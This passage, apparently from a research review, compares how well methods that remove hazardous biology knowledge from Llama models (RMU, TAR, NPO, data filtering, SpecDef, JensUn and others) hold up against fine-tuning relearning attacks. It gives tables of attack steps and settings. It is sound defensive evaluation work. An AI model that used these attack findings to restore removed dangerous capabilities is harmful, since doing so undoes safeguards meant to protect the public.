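The best direct comparison is a retest by Rosati and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models at five learning rates with three seeds each. They counted the steps each model needed to exceed 60 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives each model's average at its most effective learning rate. The last row is one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which has a different design.

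| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Steps to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 43 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | 126 |

Adding SAM to NPO barely improved its resistance to relearning. TAR resisted longest of the unlearned models, but its lead over gradient difference, which wasn't designed to resist relearning, is within the variation between seeds. At the lowest learning rate, TAR was still at 31 percent after 510 steps, so an evaluator who tried only that rate would have judged it almost perfect.

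The original model also started below the 60 percent threshold, so the attack must have taught the models something beyond what unlearning had hidden, either about biology or about the test. The counts therefore measure how many steps a model needs to reach a given ability, which can include new learning as well as the return of old knowledge. The filtered model still needed about twice as many steps as the TAR model, even though it started with a higher score.

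Of the other approaches, only SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues developed themselves, has been tested this way. The next table lists the strongest attack reported for each.

| Approach | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-aware term | 25 pairs of examples | Deception rate of 83–86% in QwQ and about 24% in R1 |
| NPO with BECON | 60 forgotten samples | 36% accuracy on WMDP biology |
| Invariant unlearning | Fine-tuning on harmless tasks | More resistant than NPO and RMU |
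| SpecDef | Merging or splitting the altered layers | Attacker can restore normal training |
| JensUn | 40 forgotten questions, 1,000 steps | 9 of 60 other questions answered |
| Distillation into a reset model | Relearning the removed skill | As slow as a never-trained model, in small models |
| Selective gradient masking | Relearning biology | Seven times as many steps as RMU |

The evidence of removal is strongest for distillation because its developers compared the distilled model with one that never had the skill. JensUn takes far less compute and resisted relearning well, but its main relearning tests used a single learning rate. TAR also looked strong until other researchers changed the attack settings. The choice of optimizer can matter just as much, since three of the five optimizer settings in *Distance Is Not Enough* did not amount to an attack. An outside test of JensUn with several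 optimizers and learning rates would take little compute and could show whether its resistance holds up.
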